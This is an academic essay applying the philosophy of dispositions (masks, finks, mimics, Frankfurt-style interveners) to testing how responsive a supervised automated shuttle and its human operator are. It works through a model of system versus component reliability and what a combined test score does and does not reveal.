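# Masked and Finkish Dispositions in Tests of Human-Machine Responsiveness

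## Masks, finks and responsiveness to reasons

People who approve or oversee human-machine systems, such as a self-driving vehicle supervised by a person, often ask whether the system would act differently if there were good reason to. This responsiveness is a disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions, as fragility consists in how a glass would behave if something hit it. The obvious test for a disposition, bringing about the conditions and watching, can give the wrong answer. Philosophers have collected cases where this happens, and some of them bear on tests of people and machines working together.

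Suppose an automated shuttle carries passengers around a business park. It is run by a driving model, trained software that turns camera images into steering and braking. The model brakes for most hazards but misses some, mainly low, dark objects on the road. An operator on board has a brake pedal and usually presses it in time. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a real case with a similar arrangement, the 2018 crash in which an Uber automated vehicle with a human test driver on board killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg. If an assessor pushes a dark crate into the shuttle's path and the shuttle stops, the assessor still doesn't know whether the model or the operator detected the crate, or whether the operator would have been watching the road on an ordinary day.

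### The simple conditional analysis

A glass can be fragile for forty years without ever breaking, so dispositions are hard to identify by observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Rudolf Carnap tried to introduce the word "soluble" through what happens to things that someone actually puts into water, which left open whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. An assessor needs to know how the shuttle would respond in untested conditions, because the hazards that matter most are the ones it has not yet met.

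Later philosophers turned to what a thing would do. On the simple conditional analysis, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed:

*x is disposed to give response r to trigger s if and only if x would give r if s occurred.*

The "if and only if" contains two claims. Whatever has the disposition would respond to the trigger, and whatever would respond to the trigger has the disposition. There are counterexamples to both.

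A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but a person who has taken the antidote can swallow it and live. Bird (2004) points out in *Antidotes all the way down?* that an antidote may work by changing the body while leaving the poison unchanged. The poison then keeps its causal basis, the property that together with the trigger causes the response. Such an antidote is a **mask**, something that stops a disposition from showing although the trigger occurs and the causal basis remains. This is a counterexample to the simple analysis because the poison has the disposition but would not kill someone who has taken the antidote.

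A **fink** removes the disposition itself as soon as the trigger occurs. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire, one disposed to carry current when a conductor touches it, connected to a machine that detects the touch and at once makes the wire dead. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) remarked that the machine could simply be a fast circuit-breaker, and gave another example. A sorcerer who likes a fragile glass leaves it unchanged but is ready to cast a spell that toughens it the instant anything hits it. The glass is just as fragile as the others from its production line, yet it would survive the blow. The simple analysis fails again, this time because the object loses the causal basis of its disposition when the trigger occurs.

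Lewis explained that a disposition can vanish before it has had its effect because many responses take time. Cracks have to spread, for example, and if the disposition disappears partway through, the response is never completed. He put less weight on cases in which an earlier sign of the trigger removes the disposition before the trigger arrives. In those cases, a defender of the simple analysis can insist that the conditional is about the trigger alone, without the earlier sign. Tests of operators run into the same complication.

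Martin's machine can also work in the other direction. The wire is dead, and the machine makes it live for as long as a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire gets a current, though the wire was dead before the test. This is a **reverse fink**, something that gives a thing a disposition only when the trigger occurs. It is a counterexample to the analysis because the conditional is true while the disposition is absent. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, notes that David Manley and Ryan Wasserman use "reverse fink" for the live wire that goes dead. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, uses it for the dead wire that becomes live, as this report does below.

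Finally, a **mimic** produces the expected behaviour in a thing that lacks the disposition. In an example that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone called the Hater of Styrofoam hears it, comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, so the conditional is true, but the dish hardly seems fragile.

Lewis drew a narrower lesson from the dish than others have. He thought that "fragile" implies breaking by a certain direct and standard process, but that not every dispositional word works that way. People rightly call HIV a lethal virus, even though it kills by disabling the body's defences so that other pathogens do the damage. So whether an indirect route counts depends on the concept in use. "Responsive", said of a shuttle, could include or exclude indirect routes. Someone who only wants the shuttle to stop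 may count the operator's braking as part of its response, but someone deciding whether to remove the operator cannot.

Several philosophers deny that these cases refute the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen hold that a glass wrapped in packing material is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Hájek similarly holds that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but, in its odd surroundings, not disposed to break when struck, just as a match that would light in a kitchen would not light in a vacuum. Lewis holds instead that dispositions belong to the thing itself, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature always share them. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to provoke because he has a very big brother. On Lewis's view, the danger comes from a disposition of the brother, not of Willie. An assessor can accept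 either view so long as the claim under test specifies the surroundings. "The driving model stops for crates" and "the shuttle stops for crates with this operator aboard" are different claims, and a successful stop may support only the claim about the shuttle.

### Receptivity and reactivity

A crate in the road is a reason to brake, so the shuttle's relevant dispositions are dispositions to respond to reasons. The most influential account of these comes from the theory of moral responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that a person has the control needed to be responsible for an action only if the action comes from the person's own reasons-responsive mechanism, where the mechanism is the process that actually led to the action. Ordinary deliberation can qualify, whereas a phobia or a potent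 drug can produce behaviour that no reason would alter. They focus on the actual process rather than on whether the person could have done otherwise, partly because of Harry Frankfurt's examples, in which someone stands ready to intervene but never has to.

Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, which is recognising reasons for acting otherwise, with reactivity, which is acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out how much of each the theory demands:

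- *Regular receptivity.* There are possible situations in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern.
- *Weak reactivity.* There is at least one possible situation in which the agent, through the same kind of mechanism, recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

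Their example is a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If the buyer would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, that is some evidence of receptivity. But if the same buyer would not recognise $6 million as a sufficient reason, the buyer's judgements don't make sense together, and the buyer fails the test.

Requiring a mechanism to react in only one possible situation sets a low bar for reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza defend it by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Many commentators have objected. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) give the example of Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport although she knows she promised to. She would leave her apartment for a million dollars, or if it were on fire,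 so her depressed deliberation still counts as weakly reactive. Coates and Swenson propose treating responsiveness as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how different the circumstances would have to be for the agent to react. A driving model that would brake for a brick wall and little else would also meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for reactivity.

Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in the theory's account of receptivity. Their character Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. The theory does not require perfect recognition, so his mechanism seems regular enough to satisfy it, yet when he slaps you he fails to recognise the only relevant reason. As one repair, they consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. The shuttle's model has a blind spot much like Tony's. The shuttle stops for pedestrians, cyclists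 and parked cars, but its good record with them is no evidence that it would stop for a dark crate.

### From persons to machines: the tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted this theory to machines. Governments and campaigners in the debate over autonomous weapons were calling for "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what the phrase meant. The paper proposed two necessary conditions for it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. *Tracking*, their version of reasons-responsiveness, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons bear.

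They modelled the tracking condition on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a system that reports whether children are present at a military target, the condition consists of two conditionals: if children were there, the system would register them, and if they were not, it would not. The system's behaviour also has to change when the commander's reasons change. Probabilistic software can qualify if its reliability meets a reasonable threshold. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say that a system tracks a reason just in case its behaviour would differ if the reason did.

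Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that sorts wolves from huskies. It does well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolf pictures have snow in them. Its accuracy conceals that it is responding to the snow, which becomes clear when it labels a husky in the snow a wolf.

Researchers have begun to run such tests on driving software. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, a scene with a cyclist ahead on a narrow road and asked whether the car should overtake. It compared the decisions with and without explicit human reasons in the prompt, then varied features of the scene, such as the time to a collision with oncoming traffic and the presence of a vehicle behind. The stated reasons moved decisions towards what experts recommended, but the models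 were more sensitive to some factors than to others. The experiment had no operator who might have hidden this unevenness.

### The same trouble in the shuttle

Tracking is a claim about what a system would do if something were the case, which is also the form of the simple conditional analysis. Fischer and Ravizza similarly use possible situations to establish that the actual mechanism has a certain dispositional feature. Anything that can cause a mismatch between a disposition and its conditional can therefore cause one between a system's responsiveness and its test results. The philosophical cases concern wires, glasses, poisons and persons, so applying them to a person and a machine together is an inference. In the shuttle, the inference would run as follows.

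| Interference | Disposition in question | What happens | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | The model's disposition to drive on towards a dark crate | The operator brakes first | No collision |
| Mimic | A disposition to stop for dark crates, which the model lacks | The operator brakes first | A stop, as if the model had responded |
| Fink | The operator's disposition to miss hazards through inattention | The test puts the operator on guard | No lapse |
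| Reverse fink | The operator's readiness to brake, absent on ordinary runs | The test puts the operator on guard | Prompt braking |

The operator's braking appears twice because it masks the model's tendency to fail and mimics an ability to respond. The operator's sudden alertness likewise removes one disposition and supplies its opposite.

The operator's braking need not count against the shuttle as a whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the system whose behaviour has to track reasons, so a shuttle that stops because its operator saw the crate may satisfy their condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) set a stricter standard in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, which applies the condition to cars that can drive themselves or hand over to a driver. They want each element of the system, including the people, to be as responsive to reasons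 as possible. By that standard the model's failure to detect crates is a defect even when nothing goes wrong, but a test of the whole shuttle can miss it because a good operator brakes for the crate. The husky in the snow exposes the classifier's flaw because nobody corrects the label before the examiner reads it.

The alertness that a test induces is harder to classify. Nozick's conditionals concern what would happen if the facts were different and the same method were in use. An assessor who stages a hazard has no guarantee that the method stays the same, because traffic cones, a stranger with a clipboard or an email about an inspection can change the operator before the crate appears. Strictly speaking, the change may then come from the signs of the test and not from the hazard, and Lewis put less weight on cases of that kind. A defender of the simple analysis can fairly reply that the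 conditional about an unannounced crate is unaffected. But the assessor has observed only the response to an announced crate, and that evidence is as misleading as if the crate itself had been the fink.

So when the shuttle stops, the assessor still has two questions to answer. What hides a component's unresponsiveness, and what does the test change?

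## Deciding whose responsiveness is being tested

When the shuttle stops for the crate, the assessor could credit the driving model, the operator or the two together. Philosophers call the thing that has a disposition its bearer. An assessor has to name the bearer before looking for masks and finks, because the operator's braking hides a failure of the model but is also part of how the model and operator respond together.

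Writers on meaningful human control differ on what must respond to human reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, require a "human-AI system" to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, meaning people and algorithms that interact during operation. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes tracking as the autonomous system's ability to adhere to human reasons, and covers the people who control it under a separate condition, tracing. Both papers take the tracking condition from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but a shuttle whose operator catches most of what its model misses could meet the condition as the first paper words it and fail it as the second does.

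### A system and its two parts

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis pointed out that dispositions can come in pairs. If he and a certain disc came together, the disc would cause in him a sensation of yellow. One could describe this as the disc's disposition to influence Lewis, as Lewis's disposition to respond to the disc, or as a disposition of the system consisting of both. The choice between these descriptions makes no difference as long as nothing interferes.

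Whose responsiveness is being tested does matter if the meeting changes one of the parts. Suppose coming near the disc would change Lewis so that he saw no yellow, but would leave the disc as it was. Lewis's disposition is then finkish, and so is the system's, but the disc's is not. The disc is still disposed to influence Lewis as he would be if he had not changed. This disposition is never manifested, because he always does change. Someone who saw no response would be wrong to conclude that the disc had lost its disposition.

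Similarly, the shuttle's operator might brake promptly for crates when driving an ordinary car, but stop watching the road closely when the model is driving smoothly. The operator then loses that readiness when paired with the model, while the model itself is unchanged. An assessor who tested the operator in a car and the model on a closed track, then combined the results, would overestimate the shuttle's responsiveness. The operator's readiness is worth measuring only aboard the shuttle, with the model driving.

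Lewis's example of Willie and his big brother helps us avoid crediting one part with what another part does. Having a brother is a relation to someone else, and the strength and temper that would do the damage are the brother's own. The driving model is in Willie's position when it comes to dark crates. A passenger may be right to feel safe, but only because the operator is alert. If the operator gets off, the shuttle will hit the crate, even though the model itself has not changed.

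### Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions

The verdict on Willie depends on Lewis's principle that exact duplicates share their dispositions. Philosophers call such properties intrinsic, because a thing has them whatever surrounds it. Lewis defended the principle with the sorcerer's glass. An unguarded duplicate from the same production line is disposed to break if struck and is not disposed to lose its fragility if struck, so the same is true of the guarded glass. The readiness to toughen the glass is a disposition of the sorcerer. The simple conditional analysis implies that the guarded glass is not disposed to break if struck, but Lewis thought the principle about duplicates clearly more plausible.

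He then built the principle into a replacement for the simple analysis. Slightly shortened, it runs:

*x is disposed to give response r to trigger s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.*

The clause about keeping B deals with finks by considering only what would happen if the causal basis stayed in place. The word "intrinsic" deals with the case of Willie. Lewis also required B to be the whole of x's own contribution to the cause. Otherwise, a glass that had half of what it needs to break, and would gain the other half only when struck, would already count as fragile. For the driving model, B would be whatever in its sensors and trained software turns an image of a dark crate into braking. The model has no such property, so on this analysis it is not disposed to stop for dark crates,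 however reliably the operator stops the shuttle.

Lewis admitted that, on his view, electrons would not be disposed to repel one another if negative charge turned out to depend on the state of some surrounding medium. He preferred that risk to calling Willie dangerous in his own right.

Jennifer McKitrick rejects the principle in her doctoral thesis, *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999). She argues that vulnerability is a disposition that a thing can lose without changing internally, for example when someone builds a fortress around it. To show that vulnerability is a disposition, she relies on features that everyone in the debate accepts as typical of one. It has a characteristic outcome, harm, and characteristic circumstances, attack. A counterfactual linking the two is typically true of vulnerable things, and the property can be named by a phrase of the form "the disposition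 to suffer harm when attacked".

She separates this claim from the weaker, undisputed one that people often have to mention other things to say which disposition they mean. Having to mention them does not make the disposition extrinsic. Cyanide, for example, is still poisonous to humans on a planet where there are no humans. Vulnerability is different because a thing's surroundings help determine whether it is vulnerable.

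Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies with the case of a city whose air defences shoot down every hostile aircraft. Park holds that the city remains vulnerable, since it would be vulnerable if someone destroyed the defences, and compares it with a glass that nobody strikes. The reply is weaker than it looks, because a city that would be vulnerable without its defences need not be vulnerable now, just as a person who would be poor without a salary need not be poor. Park has a better case with a key, another of McKitrick's examples. McKitrick says that a key loses its disposition to open a door when someone changes the lock. Park answers that the key's shape and solidity, which let it open the door, have stayed the same.

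An assessor needs to notice that requirements for machines contain words of both kinds, whether Lewis or McKitrick is right about the word "disposition". "Safe for pedestrians", said of the shuttle's driving model, works like "vulnerable" because it can become true or false when an operator boards or leaves. "Brakes for dark crates" works like "fragile" and concerns the model's own make-up. A manufacturer could truthfully make the first claim and a buyer could take it to mean the second. McKitrick also remarks that a disposition two objects have jointly can be intrinsic to the system they form. The shuttle's disposition to stop for dark crates is therefore extrinsic to the model, if the model has it at all, and intrinsic to the model and operator together. Lewis could accept that it is intrinsic to the two together without giving up his principle.

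### Masks and finks inside the bearer

The sorcerer is separate from the glass, as Martin's machine is from the wire. The shuttle's operator is separate from the driving model but part of the system of model and operator. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can contain a mask or fink for its own disposition, and the answer determines how to describe a shuttle that relies on its operator.

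In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird deny that a thing keeps a disposition when something interferes with it, at least where the interfering factor is a lasting part of the thing. Their example is a pile of uranium above critical mass. Boron rods hang over the pile, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them in when radiation rises too far.

- The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, and stays so throughout.
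- The uranium with the rods in their raised position is also disposed to melt down, but finkishly, because the mechanism outside it would lower the rods.
- The uranium, the rods and the mechanism together have no disposition to melt down, provided that the mechanism works.

So when a factor masks or finks a part's disposition, a whole that includes that factor can lack the disposition. The same applies to the shuttle. The driving model is disposed to carry on towards a dark crate. The vehicle, which includes the model and the brake pedal, has the same disposition, since the pedal has no effect until someone presses it, just as the rods have no effect until they are lowered. The vehicle and a perfectly reliable operator together lack the disposition. On this view, the operator masks an unresponsiveness that the machine still has but the whole system does not.

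Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* gives the reasoning behind the denial. Suppose the sorcerer, instead of standing guard, enchants the glass in advance so that it turns itself rubbery when struck. Handfield finds it far from clear that this glass is fragile, and thinks it is sturdy in an odd way. He draws on two tests that Sungho Choi proposed for ascribing a disposition. The first is whether the thing would respond if the trigger occurred, and the second is whether a duplicate under the same laws of nature clearly enough has the disposition. The guarded glass fails the first test but passes the second, because its unguarded duplicates are plainly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both, because every duplicate carries the same enchantment.

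Several philosophers think this goes too far. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, recounts two examples by Randolph Clarke. In one, a strong man acquires an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke still regards him as strong, since he keeps the muscles until he touches the weight. In the other, Clarke as a child broke free in a game of American football, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. Clarke says he was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked the ability. Lewis also allowed that a glass could be disposed both to break if struck and not to, as long as one of the dispositions was finkish. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones.

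Choi objects that this reasoning attributes absurd dispositions to things. If the strong man is still strong, then by the same argument aluminium is disposed to rust, because it has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, even though a layer of oxide protects it. Birds would likewise be disposed to fall, because they have the weight that makes things fall, even though healthy birds fly.

Kittle's answer has two parts. First, a trigger and a response specify a disposition only when the circumstances are also given. A metallurgist sorting metal rods at between 10 and 20 degrees above absolute zero will class some as "breaks when dropped" that she would never class that way in her kitchen, and she is right both times. In the same way, a bird may well be disposed to fall in a vacuum. Second, dispositions differ in how often the response has to follow the trigger. An irascible man need not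 lose his temper at every provocation, and a player might count as able to run the ball in if he succeeds in 30 per cent of tries, and as prone to drop it if he does so in 20 per cent. Kittle concludes that having two opposed dispositions in the same circumstances is absurd only if both are supposed to be strong. The bird's dispositions to fly and to fall are both supposed to be strong, so it has only one of them in the same circumstances, but the young Clarke could have had both of his.

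That second point matters most for the shuttle, because operators aren't fail-safe mechanisms. If an operator catches 60 per cent of the model's failures and misses the other 40 per cent, the system responds to most hazards and misses some. Kittle can describe it as having a strong disposition to respond and a weak one to miss. Handfield and Bird nearly agree, since they restrict their argument to dispositions that operate without exception and grant that opposed probabilistic ones are easier to accept. So for a system with a fallible operator, the two camps can agree on all the numbers and differ only over whether to call the model's weakness a masked disposition of the system or a disposition of one part. Under either description, we can't infer from the system's success that the model would succeed on its own.

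A temporary operator is harder to classify. Handfield and Bird discuss Michael Fara's suggestion that a temporary mask can be internal to a thing, while a permanent one removes the disposition. Someone who gets a stomach-ache from lemons still has that disposition on an afternoon when they drink milk first, but surgery that cured the problem would remove it. Many operators resemble the milk, if the company puts them aboard for a trial period and plans to withdraw them later. Handfield and Bird also doubt that the milk is part of the person, since being located inside something is not enough, just as one of them sitting in his office is not an intrinsic feature of the office. Likewise, a seat in the shuttle does not make an operator part of the system. Whether an operator who never has to act is part of it is a separate question.

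Handfield and Bird raise a further difficulty about choosing the part to test. They describe a pocket calculator whose processor could add numbers of any length, but whose ten-digit display and memory could not hold them. Whether the calculator is disposed to add correctly depends on whether one looks at the processor alone or together with its memory, and they ask for a principled reason to prefer either. They call this the privileging problem and don't claim to solve it. In an assessment, the decision that the result will inform can supply the reason. A regulator licensing a service with operators aboard needs to know about the system, while a company planning to run the shuttle without them needs to know about the model. The operators' employer needs to know how well they do with this model driving.

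### What a system score reveals about its parts

Let m be the share of hazards to which the model responds correctly by itself, and let c be the operator's catch rate, the share of the model's failures that the operator corrects in time. Out of 1,000 hazards the model misses 1,000 × (1 − m), and the operator rescues a share c of those. The share of hazards to which the whole system responds is therefore

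R = m + (1 − m)c.

The formula assumes that the operator never spoils a correct response. It does not assume that the two parts fail independently, because c covers only the hazards that the model missed. Some of these, such as a dark crate at dusk, may also be hard for the operator to detect, in which case c will be lower than the operator's success rate over all hazards.

Now suppose that a test of the whole shuttle gives R = 0.96. At least three very different shuttles would produce that result:

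- With m = 0.96 and c = 0, the model handles 960 hazards in 1,000 and the operator catches none of the other 40. The operator might as well be asleep.
- With m = 0.90 and c = 0.60, the model handles 900 and the operator catches 60 of the remaining 100.
- With m = 0.20 and c = 0.95, the model handles only 200, and the operator catches 760 of the remaining 800. The operator is very nearly driving the shuttle.

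Each shuttle fails 40 times in 1,000. If the assessor records only whether the shuttle stopped, more trials will give a more precise estimate of R but will never distinguish the three shuttles. Any value of m from 0 to 0.96 is consistent with R if the catch rate is c = (R − m)/(1 − m).

R does set some limits. Rearranging the formula gives

1 − R = (1 − m)(1 − c),

since the system fails only where the model fails and the operator does not catch the failure. Neither m nor c can be higher than R. Nor can both be below 0.80 when R is 0.96, because the product on the right would then exceed 0.04. So the assessor knows that either the model handles at least 80 per cent of the hazards by itself or the operator catches at least 80 per cent of its failures, without knowing which. One more measurement would settle it, as long as m is below 1: given R and m, the formula yields c, and given R and c,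 it yields m. A record of who braked first is not a measurement of m, however, because an alert operator may brake before the model has had time to respond.

### What a claim about the system permits

If 0.96 is good enough for the business park, the result is a reason to run this shuttle, with this operator aboard, among hazards like those in the test. It is also a reason to tell passengers how often they can expect the shuttle to respond. The three shuttles deserve the same approval on those terms.

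They diverge as soon as someone changes the arrangement. The table shows what would happen to each if the company withdrew the operator, brought in a replacement who caught 30 per cent of the model's failures, or moved the original operator to another vehicle whose model handles half of all hazards.

| Shuttle tested at R = 0.96 | Operator withdrawn | Replacement with c = 0.30 | Original operator moved to a vehicle with m = 0.50 |
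|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.96, c = 0 | 0.96 | 0.972 | 0.50 |
| m = 0.90, c = 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| m = 0.20, c = 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.975 |

The original score predicts none of these figures. The company could remove the operator from the first shuttle without any loss, but sending that operator to supervise a weaker model would be a serious mistake. The third shuttle's operator would do well in the new vehicle, but without that operator the third shuttle would miss four hazards in five.

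Even the last column is optimistic, because it assumes that the operator's catch rate stays the same in the second vehicle. That vehicle's model may fail on different hazards, or give less warning when it is about to fail. An operator who has learned that the first model overlooks dark objects on the road does not yet know what the second overlooks. The catch rate depends on both the operator and the model, much as the sensation of yellow depends on both Lewis and the disc.

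Lewis's principle about duplicates gives a rough guide to which results an assessor can carry over. A second shuttle with the same sensors and software is, for this purpose, a duplicate of the first, so a finding about the first shuttle's model is good evidence about the second's on similar roads. A finding about the first shuttle as a system doesn't carry over in this way, because the second has a different person aboard. After a software update, the shuttle is no longer a duplicate of the vehicle that the assessor tested, and an operator at the end of a night shift is not a duplicate of the same operator on a Monday morning. A claim about the system should therefore state who was aboard, which version of the model was driving and what hours the operator had worked.

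## Deciding whether a standby operator counts

On most trips the model steers the shuttle round the parked cars, no crate appears, and the operator's foot stays beside the brake pedal. An assessor judging how responsive the shuttle was on such a trip has to decide how to treat the operator, who had no effect on the journey but might have stopped the shuttle if a crate had appeared.

Since 1969, philosophers have argued about someone in much the same position as a standby operator: a counterfactual intervener, who does not act but would if events went differently. Much of the argument depends on whether, when we imagine events going differently, we imagine the intervener stepping in or still sitting idle.

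### Frankfurt's examples

Harry Frankfurt devised the intervener to refute the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt 1969) starts with a case in which Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones into forgetting his own decision, it excuses him. If he would have given in to the threat but acts on his own earlier decision, it does not excuse him, because it had no influence on what he did.

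A defender of the principle can answer that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore introduced Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal himself. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide on something else, Black will make him decide and act as Black wishes, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never does anything. Frankfurt holds that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he had no alternative. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.

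Frankfurt allows a machine, or even natural forces, to play Black's part, so the standby can be either a person or a machine. In the shuttle a person stands by while a machine drives, and in a car with automatic emergency braking a machine stands by while a person drives.

Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to do, and his methods always work, so his presence guarantees the outcome. Real operators are fallible. *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention* argues that the classic examples fail because their interveners lack agency. Whether or not that defeats Frankfurt, a shuttle operator certainly has agency, but can look away or brake too late, and so only makes an outcome more likely.

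### Holding the actual mechanism fixed

Fischer and Ravizza judge people by the mechanism that actually led to their action, and their theory supports Frankfurt's verdict. Jones's mechanism is his ordinary deliberation. He would have acted from a different mechanism if Black had stepped in, so Fischer and Ravizza disregard those situations. Left to itself, Jones's deliberation would have responded to a good reason to do otherwise. He therefore has what they call guidance control, even though he could not have acted differently. Ovenden's *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* explains that guidance control also requires people to see themselves as the agents of the behaviour that such mechanisms produce.

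The idea behind leaving Black out, as Yishai Cohen formulates it in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, is that if something makes no causal contribution to what a person does, it is irrelevant to whether that person is directly responsible for it.

On a trip without a takeover, the driving model alone controls the shuttle. If the assessor holds that mechanism fixed and assumes nobody intervenes, the shuttle would hit a dark crate. Of the three shuttles that scored 0.96 in the last section, the one whose model handles a fifth of the hazards would score 0.20 for the trip, because its operator, who catches 95 per cent of the model's failures, would add nothing to the score.

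The rule gives a sensible answer when the assessor is explaining a past event. If the shuttle stopped for a cyclist and the operator never touched the pedal, the model stopped it. But an assessor deciding whether to let the shuttle run must consider hazards it hasn't met yet, and the operator may act on some of those. Similarly, Black's idleness today makes him irrelevant to what Jones did today, but a forecast of what Jones will do tomorrow should allow for Black intervening.

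### Accounts on which the ability remains

Frankfurt's argument requires that Jones is responsible and that he could not have done otherwise. Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin accept the principle of alternate possibilities but dispute the second claim. They treat abilities as dispositions or something close to them. A disposition can survive in conditions where it would not show, so perhaps Jones's ability to do otherwise survives Black's presence.

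*Finking Frankfurt* (Cohen and Handfield 2007) explains Smith's version with characters from *Hamlet*. Claudius wants Laertes to stab Hamlet and has put a device in Laertes' brain that will force him to do it if he wavers. Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord. Because of the device, the conditional "Laertes would have refrained if he had seen reason to" is probably false. Smith replies that such a conditional is no better a guide to abilities than to fragility. Laertes can refrain although Claudius would prevent it, just as the sorcerer's glass is fragile although it would survive a blow. To find out what Laertes is able to do, Smith ignores everything outside the relevant parts of his brain, provided it is not interfering with him.

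*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) sets out Fara's account, on which someone is able to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try in those circumstances. Fara regards Black as a potential mask. Wood in a vacuum chamber is still disposed to burn when heated, even though it would not burn there, and Jones is likewise still disposed to do otherwise if he tries, even in a situation where he would not succeed.

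Vihvelin distinguishes a *narrow* ability, which is having the skills and the physical and psychological capacity to do something, from a *wide* ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. An expert cyclist with no bicycle for hundreds of miles has the narrow ability to ride but not the wide one. Narrow abilities are intrinsic. According to Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, Vihvelin analyses many of them as dispositions to do something in response to trying to do it, using a formula adapted from Lewis's reformed analysis. On her view, we have free will because we have a bundle of such dispositions and live in surroundings where we can exercise them.

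Vihvelin noticed that writers on Frankfurt had been conflating two kinds of intervener. She distinguished them in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* and, according to Franklin's review, named them Bodyguards and Preemptors in her later book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*.

- A *Bodyguard* acts when the subject begins to do the unwanted thing. In an old example of John Locke's, someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door, and the man wakes up and is content to stay. The door will stop him only if he tries to leave. So he can at least try, and Vihvelin concludes that no Bodyguard can deprive anyone of every alternative.
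- A *Preemptor* acts on an earlier sign, such as a blush or a twitch, before the subject has even begun. Frankfurt's Black is of this kind. Vihvelin holds that a Preemptor who stays idle takes nothing away at all.

Vihvelin's argument about Preemptors concerns a bet. She always bets on heads, and you bet on tails. Each morning, her friend Black can predict that evening's toss. If he foresees tails, he fixes the coin so that it must land heads, and if he foresees heads, he does nothing. Today he did nothing, and the coin lands heads. Vihvelin argues that you lost fairly, because nobody interfered with the coin and it could have landed tails. She adds that you would be crazy to go on betting now that you know about Black, because the coin never will land tails, even on the evenings when it can.

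An assessor has to predict how future trips will go. Even if an idle operator changed nothing about what the model could have done on a past trip, the operator's readiness to step in should still affect what the assessor expects on the next one.

Vihvelin's distinction also applies to takeovers in a company's log. A takeover is evidence that the model was failing if the operator acted as a Bodyguard, braking only when the shuttle failed to slow. A Preemptor brakes on first spotting a dark shape, so the takeover is evidence only that the operator expected the model to fail.

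### Objections to these accounts

Franklin criticises Vihvelin's treatment of Preemptors. Vihvelin counts something as an obstacle to an action only if the person would try and fail because of it. A Preemptor stops the person from even trying, so it is not an obstacle by her definition. Franklin replies that something that makes it impossible even to try looks like a prime example of an obstacle, and he finds no defence of the definition in her book.

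Whittle distinguishes global abilities from local ones. Sally can sing, but freezes whenever her aunt is present. She has the global ability to sing, since she can succeed in a wide range of situations, but not the local ability to sing with her aunt there. Similarly, Jones has the global ability to do otherwise but not the local ability to do otherwise with Black's device in place. Whittle argues that the local ability is more obviously relevant to responsibility. If Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair, his global ability to swim is no reason to blame him for failing to save a drowning child.

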